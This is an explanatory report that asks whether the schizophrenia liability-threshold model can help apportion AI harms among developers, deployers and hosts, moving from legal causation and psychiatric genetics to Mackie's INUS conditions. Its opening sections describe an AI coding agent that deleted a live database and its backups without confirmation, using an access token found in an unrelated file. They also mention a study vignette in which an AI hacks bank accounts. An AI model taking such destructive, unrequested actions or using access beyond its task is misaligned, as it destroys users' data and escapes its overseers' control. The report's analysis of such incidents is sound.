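# Attributing AI harms to several conditions at once: the schizophrenia threshold model as a template

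## The question, and an example of a failure with three necessary conditions

Schizophrenia is a psychiatric disorder whose symptoms include hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking. Many genetic and environmental factors contribute to the risk of developing it, and almost none is enough alone. Geneticists model the illness as the crossing of a threshold on a hidden scale of susceptibility. Failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also depend on several conditions at once. For example, one company trains a model, another deploys it, a third stores the data, and each does something without which the harm would not have occurred. Investigators then have to explain the failure, and courts have to decide who pays. Whether the genetic model can help with either task is an open question.

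### The deleted records

Suppose a wholesaler keeps its order records with a software company. The software company does routine maintenance with an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer by itself. An employee of the software company asks the agent to clear up some duplicate entries. The agent issues a command that deletes the whole database and its backups. The wholesaler loses $900,000 from rebuilding the records and missing business in the meantime.

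Three conditions had to hold for this to happen:

- The developer, meaning the company that trained the model, released a model that ran destructive commands without asking anyone first.
- The deployer, meaning the company that put the model into service (here the software company), gave the agent write access to live data.
- A hosting firm kept the backups where the same command reached them.

If any one of these conditions had been absent, the customer would have lost nothing. If the model had asked, the employee would have refused. With read-only access, the command would have failed. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, the software company would have restored everything before the customer noticed. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, and only the one with all three present harms the customer. A set of conditions that must all be present for the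 harm to occur is a conjunction.

The list leaves out other necessary conditions, such as the employee's request and the electricity. The three conditions are on the list because, in each case, a company could have done something different and had some reason to. Psychologists call choosing some necessary conditions over others "cause selection", and Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, point out that it comes before any question of proof.

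A real event comes close to the example. In April 2026 PocketOS, a small firm which provides booking software to car-rental businesses, lost its live database in nine seconds. The agent involved was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By the founder's account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed deletion of live data, and the hosting firm's interface required no confirmation. The backups were in the same volume. Railway, the hosting firm, documents that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

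The match isn't perfect. PocketOS had not knowingly given the agent write access to live data. And Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered the database, so the damage was an outage of more than a day and a good deal of manual emergency work.

The published accounts also disagree about which of the necessary conditions to call the cause, though almost nobody disputes the sequence of events. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and excuses PocketOS for storing the token, arguing that nobody had warned the firm what the token could do. Abdelwahab mentions the agent's misreading of its task, an old interface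 with no way to undo a deletion, and a token with far more access than the work required. The two firms also dispute whether PocketOS could have had a token with narrower access. Crane says Railway offered none, while Abdelwahab says the right kind existed but was hard to pick out.

### What an investigator asks and what a court asks

An investigator asks what to change so that the same thing does not happen again. The clearest model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Under its procedural rules (NTSB, 2022), the board determines one or more probable causes and issues safety recommendations, but does not try to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". Companies involved in an accident may send technical staff to help, but not lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers.

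An investigator could recommend any of three changes, each of which would have been enough to prevent the loss of the deleted records. It makes sense to choose one that is cheap, reliable and protects the most people next time. That may well be moving the backups, even if the hosting firm was the least careless of the three parties. Abdelwahab reports that after the PocketOS deletion, Railway put a 48-hour delay on deletions through the interface the agent had used, and also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway could do this before anyone settled whose fault the deletion was. An investigator can also recommend all three changes at once, since recommendations, unlike shares of blame, don't have to add up to a fixed total.

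A court asks who pays, and its answer does have to add up, to $900,000 and no more. Four legal terms come into it.

A **but-for cause** is a condition without which the harm would not have happened. All three conditions in the example pass this test. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on AI harms. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of its expert group, reports that the taskforce saw no particular difficulty in applying the but-for test to them. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English courts may accept a looser test, "material contribution", where several parties each breached a duty and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for the harm. The example does not need the looser test, because each contribution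 to the deletion of the records was necessary. If anything, the but-for test is too broad, since the employee's harmless request also passes it.

**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care, by someone who owed a duty to take it, that causes foreseeable harm. This definition rules out some but-for causes. For instance, the customer would have to show that a reasonable deployer would not have let the agent write to live data. The three companies could fare quite differently. According to Whittaker's summary, a careless user of AI is likely to have to pay for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to have to pay for harm from uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

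According to Lawfare, the general duty of care in US law concerns harm to persons and property, with more limited duties for other injuries. Lost records and lost business do not fit easily within that general duty. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should extend it to economic injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, which suggests that a claimant cannot yet count on it. Contracts between the companies may settle much of the matter anyway. In this example, we assume that the customer can sue all three for this kind of loss and that no contract prevents it, so the remaining issues are causation, fault and shares.

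A **product defect** is a flaw that makes a product less safe than the law requires. Lawyers distinguish a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its design, from a design defect, which every item shares. A manufacturer can owe damages for a manufacturing defect even if it wasn't careless. For design defects in the United States, however, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that an influential 1998 restatement of product law moved to a test that weighs risk against utility, which is closer to negligence. A model that never asks before deleting seems to have a design defect, because every copy behaves the same way. But Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks the distinction does not map neatly onto AI and would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In England, the claim might fail before this question arises, since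 the taskforce thought that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" under the current statute.

An **indivisible injury** is a harm no part of which can be traced to one party alone. Death is the standard example, and the deleted records are another, because one command deleted them all. If the agent had wiped the 2024 orders and a separate fault at the hosting firm had destroyed the 2025 orders, a court could value the two losses separately. Dividing responsibility, or the sum to be paid, among several parties is called apportionment. It is still possible for an indivisible injury, but it needs some basis other than tracing the damage.

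### Two meanings of "liability"

In genetics, a person's latent liability is their unobserved total susceptibility to a disease. This is unrelated to legal liability, which is an obligation to pay for a harm. A high latent liability to schizophrenia doesn't imply fault or a legal obligation. The phrase "liability-threshold model" uses the genetic sense throughout this report.

"Threshold" can mislead in the same way. In the genetic model, it is the level of latent liability above which a person counts as affected. Lawyers also speak of a threshold of proof. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) describes an "all-or-nothing" rule under which a defendant pays in full if the probability that they caused the loss exceeds 50%. That threshold is a level of confidence about what happened, not a count of the risk factors present.

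### The argument in four premises

The case for using schizophrenia as a template runs like this:

1. Many AI harms need several conditions at once.
2. The schizophrenia model describes harms of that kind.
3. The model says how much each factor contributed.
4. Courts and investigators can use such contributions.

If all of this is true, a judge or investigator who had the deleted records could treat the three conditions as risk factors, work out each company's contribution, and act on it. The argument fails if any one of its premises is false, although a more modest use of the model might still work. No established school supports the argument, and neither Kim nor Carro and Lagnado appeal to psychiatric genetics when they discuss shared causation.

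The premise that many AI harms need several conditions is the easiest to believe, but it is still not easy to prove. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on more than 200 reviewed cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and sorts the routes to harm into six kinds, including AI failures, misuse and failures of human oversight. Several can be active at once, and a model's poor performance often occurs alongside poor oversight by the people around it. Kim reaches a similar view from a legal perspective and compares AI harm to a brick falling on a pedestrian, where gravity, bad engineering and the pedestrian's choice of route may all have played a part. But two things can go wrong at the same time without each being necessary for the harm. Showing that each was necessary requires working out what would have happened without it,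 and a database built largely on press reports rarely contains enough information to do that. Detailed investigations of single failures are better evidence, where they exist.

Whether the schizophrenia model describes harms of that kind depends on whether its factors add up or must all be present. Each condition in the example is necessary for the failure but insufficient alone. A risk factor for a disease may be insufficient alone without being necessary, if other factors can make up for its absence. The evidence comes from genetic studies of twins and families, and from studies of how genetic and environmental risks combine.

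Simple arithmetic raises a problem for the premise about contributions. The natural way to measure a condition's contribution is to remove it and see how much harm disappears. Removing the developer's, the deployer's or the hosting firm's condition would each eliminate the whole $900,000 loss, so the three contributions add up to $2.7 million. The genetic model's best-known figure, heritability, does not solve this problem, because it is the share of differences in latent liability across a population that is associated with genetic differences, not a share of any one person's illness. The more relevant work is by epidemiologists and philosophers, on whether interacting causes have separate shares at all.

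The last premise is really two, because an investigator can do without shares but a court often can't, at least where damages must be divided by fault. Some courts already award damages by percentage, but the percentage isn't always a share of fault. Under the proportional rule that Kim describes, a defendant pays according to the likelihood that it caused the loss. That likelihood reflects uncertainty about what happened, and in the example there is no doubt about what each company did. There is also the prior question of how far causation in law differs from causation in science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* counts among the basic questions. If the difference is large, a sound scientific figure could still be the wrong one for a judge to use. US law on this point is still developing. The American Law Institute, whose work guides many US courts,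 approved a project on principles of civil liability for AI only in October 2024.

People's untrained judgments of shares are not very steady either. Carro and Lagnado gave British and American participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the system had each caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The user averaged about 51. When another group read about the same system described as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's average fell to about 25, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. The participants were online volunteers reading a short story, not jurors hearing evidence, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a courtroom. Studies of real juries, and the statutes that govern how they divide fault,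 are more direct evidence on whether courts can use contributions. The way companies respond to the rule is also more direct evidence, because a hosting firm, unlike a gene, can change its behavior, for example by moving its backups if it expects to pay a third of every such loss.

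## The liability-threshold model and what schizophrenia research shows

Geneticists use the liability-threshold model for all-or-none traits that run in families but don't follow the simple ratios a single gene produces. The geneticist Sewall Wright proposed it in 1934 to explain the number of toes on guinea pigs. L. B. Crittenden in 1961, and Falconer in *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases* (1965), worked out how to estimate the strength of heredity from illness rates among patients' relatives. In 1967 Irving Gottesman and James Shields argued that the model suited schizophrenia. Wray and Visscher, in *Quantitative genetics of binary disease traits*, note that few human geneticists adopted it. In the 1970s most still expected each case of a common disease to have a single cause, usually a mutation and sometimes an event such as a head injury.

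### A hidden scale with a cut-off

Doctors can grade patients by the severity of their symptoms but have no similar way to measure how close a healthy person came to falling ill. Falconer proposed latent liability, a scale on which healthy people also have a position. Liability includes both inborn tendency and "the whole combination of external circumstances" that make the disease more or less likely. For an infectious disease, it includes contact with the germ as well as the state of a person's immune defenses.

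*Accounting for age of onset and family history improves power* sets out the model in its modern form:

L = G + E

A person's latent liability, L, is the sum of a genetic part, G, and a part for everything else, E. G and E are independent and normally distributed (they follow bell curves), with variances h² and 1 − h², so L has variance 1. The average of L is zero. A person is affected if L reaches the threshold T. The disease's frequency determines T. If 1% of people have the disease, T is the point with 1% of the population above it.

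The heritability, h², is the share of the total variance due to genetic differences. Falconer defined it slightly more narrowly, counting only the genetic effects that add up gene by gene and not those that depend on particular combinations of genes.

Nobody can measure latent liability directly, so researchers are free to choose a scale on which it follows a bell curve. But Curnow and Smith (1975), in *Multifactorial Models for Familial Diseases in Man*, point out that the model makes a real assumption about families, which is that the liabilities of several relatives follow a joint normal distribution. Liability also has to be continuous, which rules out a disease that depends mainly on one powerful gene.

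The lifetime risk of schizophrenia is about 1%. On a bell curve, 1% of people are more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so T is 2.33. The people above that point have an average latent liability of 2.67, so the average patient is only about a third of a standard deviation past the threshold.

If the heritability is 0.8, the average latent liability of a patient's siblings should be 0.5 × 0.8 × 2.67, or 1.07, because they share half of the patient's genetic variation. That is 1.26 below the threshold, so their risk is about 10.4%, the share of a bell curve that lies beyond that distance. An identical twin shares all of the genetic variation, so the average is 0.8 × 2.67, or 2.13. That is only 0.19 below the threshold, and the risk is about 42%.

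Falconer used the same relationship in the other direction, to get from observed risks to heritability:

h² = (T − T_R) / (r × a)

Here T_R is the distance from the relatives' average to the threshold, r is the fraction of genetic variation they share with the patient, and a is the patients' average latent liability.

This method is approximate because it assumes that liability varies as much among patients' relatives as in the general population and follows the same bell curve. Neither assumption is quite true. Falconer (1967), in *The inheritance of liability to diseases with variable age of onset*, acknowledged that a mistaken assumption made the method unreliable for twins. Curnow (1972), in *The Multifactorial Model for the Inheritance of Liability to Disease*, calculated the risks exactly, and the same starting values give 8.7% for a sibling and 37.7% for an identical twin. The risk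 is about 20% for someone with two affected siblings and about 41% for someone with two affected parents. The approximation also underestimates heritability when used to calculate it from relatives' risk. If the true sibling risk is 8.7%, the formula gives 0.72 instead of 0.8.

### Adding factors together

An exposure works in the model just as a gene does, by moving a person along the scale. Suppose that some exposure adds 0.5 to latent liability. For a person about whom nothing else is known, the distance to the threshold falls from 2.33 to 1.83, and the risk rises from 1% to about 3.4%. The same exposure has very different effects on the risks of patients' relatives, here by Falconer's approximation:

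| Person | Distance below the threshold | Risk without the exposure | Risk with the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the general population | 2.33 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Sibling of a patient | 1.26 | 10.4% | 22.4% |
| Identical twin of a patient | 0.19 | 42% | 62% |

The exposure adds 2.4 percentage points to the first person's risk, 12 to the sibling's and 20 to the twin's, even though it adds exactly 0.5 to liability in every row. The increases differ because liability follows a bell curve, and some groups have far more people just below the threshold than others. Nothing in the model makes the exposure and the family background reinforce each other, although the unequal increases make it look as if they do.

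Two factors interact on a given scale when their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict. The standard model adds factors on the scale of latent liability, without assuming that they interact there. The same factors therefore interact strongly on the scale of risk, as Visscher and Wray (2015) stress in *Concepts and Misconceptions about the Polygenic Additive Model Applied to Disease*. *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* adds that when researchers score people as affected or unaffected, most of the genetic variance is non-additive, especially for rare diseases. So anyone who cites schizophrenia as an example of causes acting in combination needs to say which scale they mean.

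Because the factors add together, they can also substitute for one another. A person can reach the threshold of 2.33 through genes, circumstances or any mixture of the two, and no particular factor is required. The case of the deleted records was different, because the loss required all three conditions at once.

### A threshold or a smooth curve

The liability-threshold model doesn't require the threshold to be a physical event, such as a point at which something in the brain fails, and the data can't confirm that it is one.

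To see why, we can look at the genetic part of latent liability, again with a heritability of 0.8. Someone whose genetic part is average reaches the threshold only if everything else adds a very large amount of liability, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. The chance of reaching the threshold is 11% for someone whose genetic part is two standard deviations above average, and 79% at three standard deviations. Risk rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as the genetic part increases.

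A second researcher could therefore drop the threshold, say that risk rises along this curve, and attribute the rest to chance. Curnow showed that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, as long as the chance element for one person is independent of that for another. They predict the same number of affected siblings, twins and children, so counts of affected relatives can't distinguish them. Curnow and Smith preferred the curve and called an abrupt threshold "less acceptable biologically". The exact form of the curve hardly matters. Visscher and Wray report that the logistic curve, which epidemiologists routinely use, leads to almost the same conclusions about genes.

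Not every curve works, though. Curnow and Smith criticize an earlier proposal in which risk grew exponentially with latent liability. This made the algebra easy, but gave people with the highest liability a probability of illness above one.

The threshold is a device for turning a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no outcome. Schizophrenia may have a real tipping point, but the model's success is not evidence of one.

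### Families, twins and adoptees

Close relatives of a person with schizophrenia have roughly ten times the usual risk of the illness. According to *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia*, Gottesman and Shields put the risk at 10.1% for siblings, 12.8% for children and 5.6% for parents. All three kinds of relative share half of the patient's genetic variation, so under the model all three figures should give the same heritability. Falconer's formula gives 0.79, 0.89 and 0.55, respectively. The estimate from parents is lower, probably because people with schizophrenia marry and have children less often than others, which makes the illness less common among parents.

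Twin studies compare identical pairs, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal pairs, who share about half their genetic variation. The usual measure is concordance, the share of patients' twins who also have the illness. Franz Kallmann, an early psychiatric geneticist, reported 86% concordance for identical twins. *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness* attributes much of that figure to severe methodological problems and gives 38% to 48% for later studies that corrected them. In *Refutation of the General Single-Locus Model for the Etiology of Schizophrenia*, O'Rourke, Gottesman and colleagues (1982) collected six twin studies, with 247 identical and 421 fraternal pairs. Concordance ranged from 35% to 68% for identical twins and from 9% to 26% for fraternal twins.

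In the model, a strong genetic influence produces a concordance below one half when the disease is rare. With an exact version of the formula, a concordance of 38% to 48% corresponds to a heritability of about 0.80 to 0.86, if genes alone make twins alike. The patient's identical twin is on average just short of the threshold, so modest differences in circumstances decide who crosses it. Wray and Visscher complain that human geneticists still confuse concordance with heritability. Published estimates of the heritability of schizophrenia are mostly similar to those calculated from concordance. *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* cites 79% to 85%, and *Molecular Signatures of Schizophrenia and Insights into Potential Biological Convergence* gives 60% to 80%.

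But relatives share more than genes. Fraternal twins are genetically no closer than ordinary siblings, so the two groups should have the same risk if genes explained everything. *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* gives a risk of 15% for fraternal twins and 6% for siblings. Differences in how studies find and count cases may explain some of the gap, but the twins' shared womb and childhood are obvious candidates for the rest.

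Adoption studies better separate the influence of genes from that of the household. Curnow and Smith reproduce a study by David Rosenthal of 33 adoptees with schizophrenia and 33 without it. Among the biological relatives of the first group, 13 of 150 had schizophrenia (8.7%), against 3 of 156 for the second (1.9%). Among the adoptive relatives, the first group had the lower rate, with 2 of 74 (2.7%) against 3 of 83 (3.6%). The numbers are small, and biological mothers may affect their children's risk through pregnancy as well as genes. Still, if growing up in the same household were the main reason schizophrenia runs in families, the adoptive relatives of the patients should have had the higher rate.

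### One gene or many

High heritability is compatible with a single gene causing the illness, and for decades many psychiatrists expected to find one. Some versions of the single-gene theory allowed for carriers who never became ill and for cases that occurred without the gene.

A single-gene model ties the risks of different relatives together. Identical twins always share both copies of a gene, while siblings inherit the same two copies only a quarter of the time. Under the formulas that O'Rourke and colleagues used, the siblings' extra risk, beyond the general 1%, must be between a quarter and a half of the identical twins' extra risk. In one of the studies they examined, by Eliot Slater, 68% of patients' identical twins were also ill. The siblings' risk should then have been at least 18%, but Slater found 5.4%. The best-fitting single-gene model gave 34% for the twins and 10% for the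 siblings, which is too low for the twins and too high for the siblings.

The threshold model allows a steeper fall in risk from twin to sibling. With a heritability of 0.8, Curnow's exact figures give a sibling about a fifth of the twin's extra risk.

O'Rourke and colleagues found four studies with all the necessary figures. At a population risk of 1%, they could reject the single-gene model for three. The fourth, by Gottesman and Shields, was compatible with a single gene unless the population risk was as high as 2.4%. Earlier, Kidd and Cavalli-Sforza had fitted both a single-gene and a many-gene model to pooled data, while Matthysse and Kidd had found that neither model could predict the rate in identical twins. Ruling out a single gene did not establish the threshold model, which O'Rourke and colleagues proposed only as one of several candidates for further work.

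*Resolving genetic models for the transmission of schizophrenia* (1985) compared single-gene and threshold models using pooled risks for nine classes of relatives. The single-gene model did not fit the risks. A threshold model with many genes and no shared family environment did, and adding a shared environment improved the fit significantly. Pooling is a weakness because it hides differences between studies in how doctors diagnosed the illness and found the families, but fitting nine classes of relatives is a much harder test than fitting two or three.

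A compromise theory from the psychologist Paul Meehl lasted longer. It held that one gene was necessary for schizophrenia but not sufficient, and that many other genes modified its action. According to *Genetics of Schizophrenia*, the idea of one or a few necessary genes survived until fairly recently. Later DNA research found evidence against it. Of the genetic theories, this one most resembles the deleted records, because it has a condition without which the harm can't occur.

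### What researchers found in the genome

The first DNA studies of schizophrenia used linkage analysis, which traces genetic markers through families with several patients. This method had located the genes for Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis, but it failed for schizophrenia. *The daunting polygenicity of mental illness* treats this failure as evidence against one or a few powerful variants, even within heavily affected families, and for many variants of small effect, "with none being necessary or sufficient".

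Researchers then turned to genome-wide association studies, which use large samples to search the whole genome for common variants that are more frequent in patients than in healthy people. If risk comes from a great many small effects, small studies should find almost nothing and larger ones should find more. According to Visscher and Wray, a 2009 study of about 3,000 patients and 3,000 controls found one location in the genome associated with schizophrenia. By 2014, a study with about 37,000 patients had found 108. *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms* gives a later total of 287, from 76,755 patients and 243,649 controls.

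Most of the people in these studies had European ancestry, but more recent evidence suggests that the pattern isn't limited to that population. *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations* (2026) describes the many-gene basis of the illness as mostly shared across populations, although individual findings from European samples generalize poorly to people of African ancestry.

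Each common variant has a very small effect on risk. The Transmitter's *Why hasn't genetics taught us more about schizophrenia?* says that carriers are often only about 1% more likely than other people to have the illness. If that means a rise in risk from 1% to 1.01%, the variant adds about 0.004 to latent liability, and more than a hundred such variants would be needed to match the exposure in the table above.

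Rare variants can have much larger effects. The Transmitter counts about a dozen genes in which they raise the odds of schizophrenia substantially, in some cases more than tenfold. A tenfold rise in the odds takes a 1% risk to about 9%, which in the model is a shift of one standard deviation. *Whole-exome sequencing analysis identifies risk genes for schizophrenia* (Chick, Holmans and colleagues, 2025) searched the protein-coding parts of the genome. It added eight genes to the list, two of them with strong evidence, according to Neuroscience News' *Eight New Genes Linked to Schizophrenia Revealed*.

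Other rare variants delete or duplicate a whole stretch of DNA. *Contribution of copy number variants to schizophrenia in East Asian populations* combined 20,903 East Asian patients and 23,258 controls with a European sample, and raised the number of locations where such variants are known to be linked to schizophrenia from 7 to 15. The variants had effects of similar size in both populations but differed in how common they were.

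*A Brief Introduction to Genomics and Single-cell Analysis for Psychiatric Disorders* suggests that ten of the rare-variant genes act almost as single-gene causes. That seems too strong. On the figures above, about nine in ten carriers of a variant that raises the odds tenfold do not have schizophrenia, and The Transmitter also notes that people without the illness carry these variants. The variants are not necessary for schizophrenia either, since they account for only a tiny fraction of cases.

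### Exposures

The effects of circumstances are much harder to measure. Researchers can't randomly assign people to childhoods or habits, and people with a given exposure usually differ from others in other ways too. For example, heavy cannabis users develop psychosis more often than other people, but some may have started because of early symptoms, or because the genes that raise the risk of psychosis also make cannabis use more likely. Reports of psychosis after heavy chatbot use are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

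Family history doesn't separate genes from circumstances either. *Familial risk and childhood adversity interplay in the onset of psychosis* compared 224 patients with 250 controls. About 17% of the patients and 5% of the controls had a family history of psychosis, roughly a fourfold difference in the odds. Shared genes could explain this, but so could living with a parent or sibling who is seriously ill. If a study uses family history to measure genetic risk and finds that childhood adversity is worse for people with that history, it may only show that two kinds of adversity are worse than one.

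A proper test of interaction needs separate measures of genetic risk and exposure in a large number of people, to see whether the exposure raises latent liability more in those at high genetic risk. Finding more additional cases among them isn't enough, because the additive model already predicts that. In the table, the same shift of 0.5 produced five times as many additional cases among siblings as in the general population.

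Visscher and Wray reviewed common diseases in general and found little evidence of widespread interaction on the scale of latent liability, either between genes or between genes and environment. A particular gene and a particular exposure might still interact in schizophrenia. But researchers in this field assume by default that factors add on this scale, so a claim of interaction needs its own evidence.

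### Objections and replies

The model had fierce critics in the 1970s. Wray and Visscher quote a description of it as "tautological, based on grandiose assumptions, having no experimental support". The criticism is partly fair, because the hidden scale, the bell curve and the threshold are all conventions, and some value of heritability will nearly always fit if a researcher has only the population's risk and the siblings' risk. The model becomes testable when one heritability has to account for twins, siblings, children and more distant relatives together, as in the 1985 comparison. Visscher and Wray describe another possible test. If researchers knew every risk variant and its effect, they could predict each person's probability of illness and compare the predictions with who became ill.

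Visscher and Wray also count the steady growth in genetic findings as a successful prediction of the threshold model. The prediction was correct, but almost any model with many small genetic effects would have made it. They call the threshold model one of many possible models and prefer it because it is the simplest, with only two quantities to estimate. The evidence for this particular way of combining small contributions is therefore weaker than the very strong evidence that many such contributions exist.

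A second complaint is that the simple calculation counts everything that makes relatives alike as genetic. *Familial co-aggregation and shared heritability*, which applies the model to national health registers, states this as an assumption. In 1975 Curnow and Smith wrote that any study of a familial disease should begin by separating shared genes from shared environment, and that researchers very often ignored this step. The adoption results partly address this complaint for schizophrenia.

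As a check, *Resolving genetic models for the transmission of schizophrenia* also applied its method to tuberculosis, an infection, and found a strong effect of family environment and no genetic effect. The method therefore doesn't find a genetic effect for every disease. The Transmitter cites a heritability estimate of around 0.5 for tuberculosis to make almost the opposite point, that a disease can be substantially heritable even when a bacterium causes it. Both results could be right, because heritability depends on the population. If only some families are exposed to the bacterium, exposure explains most of the differences in who gets the disease, but if nearly everyone is exposed, genes for resistance explain more of them.

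Peptic ulcer was one of the four diseases in Falconer's original paper, with an estimated heritability of 37%. Researchers later traced most ulcers to a bacterium or to common painkillers. The estimate may still have been correct, because it described who got ulcers in the population of the time and did not identify the bacterium.

Falconer warned that even a very high heritability does not mean treatment or prevention will fail, because heritability reflects only the circumstances that people in the study experienced. A new treatment or preventive measure may fall outside that range. This matters as much for investigators of AI harms as for doctors, because an investigator's job is to recommend measures that nobody has yet tried.

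Critics also complain that the model has explained very little. The Transmitter compares schizophrenia to a car that has stopped because of a broken axle. A mechanic who knew this might check the other axle on the next car, but not the battery or the fuel pump, unless the mechanic already knew how cars work. On this view, the more than 300 locations found in the genome have not revealed a common pathway. *A Brief Introduction to Genomics and Single-cell Analysis for Psychiatric Disorders* gives a more hopeful account, in which both common and rare variants point to genes active at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. But that is still a long way from a mechanism, and Maserrat and Cairns (2025), in *A review of post-GWAS studies in schizophrenia*, accept that researchers can link only a small proportion of the risk to known biology. Defenders reply that the model was never meant to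 supply a mechanism. Visscher and Wray argue that researchers can estimate how much genes matter without knowing how the disease works, as animal breeders have done successfully for years. This reply is fair, but it accepts that the model measures contributions without identifying what went wrong.

Schizophrenia may also be several diseases rather than one. O'Rourke and colleagues assumed a single disease for their test, which is unlikely according to The Transmitter. If several diseases are mixed together, a variant with a large effect in one will appear to have a small effect on schizophrenia as a whole. Part of the evidence for many small effects could therefore come from averaging over different diseases. This is hard to test because doctors have no blood test or scan to sort patients by disease.

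Nearly all of this evidence concerns populations, which is its most awkward limitation for a court judging a single event. *Post-zygotic genomic changes in glutamate and dopamine pathway genes may explain discordance* looked at identical twins of whom only one had schizophrenia. In the model, the affected twin must have acquired something else, such as a new mutation or a harmful exposure, that carried that twin across the threshold. The paper calls this an attractive hypothesis that had remained untested, mainly for lack of suitable data. Researchers can estimate with some confidence how many of a thousand such twins will fall ill, but they can't yet measure how far one patient was from the threshold or tell which of the patient's many risk factors made the difference.

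## Factors that add up and factors that must all be present

In the liability-threshold model, risk factors add up, so one can substitute for another. The records were deleted only because all three conditions were present, and no other factor could have replaced any of them. AI failures can have either structure.

In an invented example of factors that add up, a bank uses an AI system that scores accounts for signs of fraud and freezes any account that scores 100 or more. Four data suppliers each send a false report about the same customer, worth 45, 40, 35 and 30 points. The total is 150, so the system freezes the account. No report is enough alone, but none is necessary, because removing any one would still leave a score of at least 105. If the fourth supplier had sent nothing, the score would have been 120, and each of the other three reports would have been necessary to reach 100.

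Whether a factor in a sum is a but-for cause therefore depends on how far the total exceeds the threshold. This also holds in the liability-threshold model, where a common variant that raises the risk of schizophrenia from 1% to 1.01% is a but-for cause for only about one in a hundred of the patients who carry it. The others would have become ill anyway. By contrast, the records would not have been deleted if any one of the three conditions had been absent.

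### Sufficient sets

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced a way to describe both structures. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a "sufficient cause" as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, which means that if any condition is missing, the rest are not enough. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Rothman's example, which *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* repeats, was cholera. Drinking contaminated water doesn't guarantee cholera, because other factors must also be present, but it is a necessary factor if it belongs to every sufficient cause of cholera. Most diseases have several sufficient causes, and most known component causes belong to only some of them.

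To apply this to the deleted records, an investigator would first list a set of conditions that together guaranteed the loss, including the model's readiness to run destructive commands, its write access, the backups within reach, and background conditions such as the employee's request. The investigator would then remove anything that made no difference, such as the time of day, and look for other sets that could have produced the same loss. In one such set, an administrator types the wrong command by hand, and the command can reach the backups. That set includes neither the AI model nor its access. Moving the backups out of reach would prevent the loss in both cases, while training the model to ask first would prevent it only in the case involving the model.

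Rothman and Greenland also explain that a component has no fixed strength, because its effect depends on how common the other components are. Suppose that 20% of deployers give agents write access to live data and that 30%, independently, keep their backups within the agent's reach. A model that issues a destructive command will then destroy both the live data and the backups at 6% of deployers. If hosting firms move backups until only 3% of deployers have them within reach, the figure falls to 0.6%, although the model's behavior has not changed.

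The philosopher J. L. Mackie had worked out a similar idea a decade earlier in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). He imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire.

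In Mackie's notation, A is an INUS condition of a result P if P occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X is enough alone. X stands for the other conditions that must be present with A to produce P, and Y covers all the other sets of conditions that would produce it. For the deleted records, A could be the write access, X the model's behavior together with the position of the backups, and Y the administrator's slip or anything else that would have caused the same loss.

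If the investigator considers only the agent's maintenance job, there is no Y, and the write access was simply necessary. Mackie calls the range of cases under consideration the causal field. The answer to "What causes influenza?" depends on whether the question is about people in general or only people already exposed to the virus. Similarly, "Why did this agent delete the records?" and "Why do customers lose records?" can have different answers.

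According to Mackie, the statement "A caused P" often makes four claims:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of P.
2. A was present.
3. The rest of A's sufficient set was present.
4. No sufficient set without A was present.

The fourth claim is a problem when factors add up. In the bank example, all four reports were present, and any three of them form a sufficient set. For each report, the other three were sufficient without it, so on this account no single report caused the freeze. The NESS test, which *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* treats as a specific version of Mackie's idea, would count all four reports as causes, because each is a necessary element of a sufficient set that was present.

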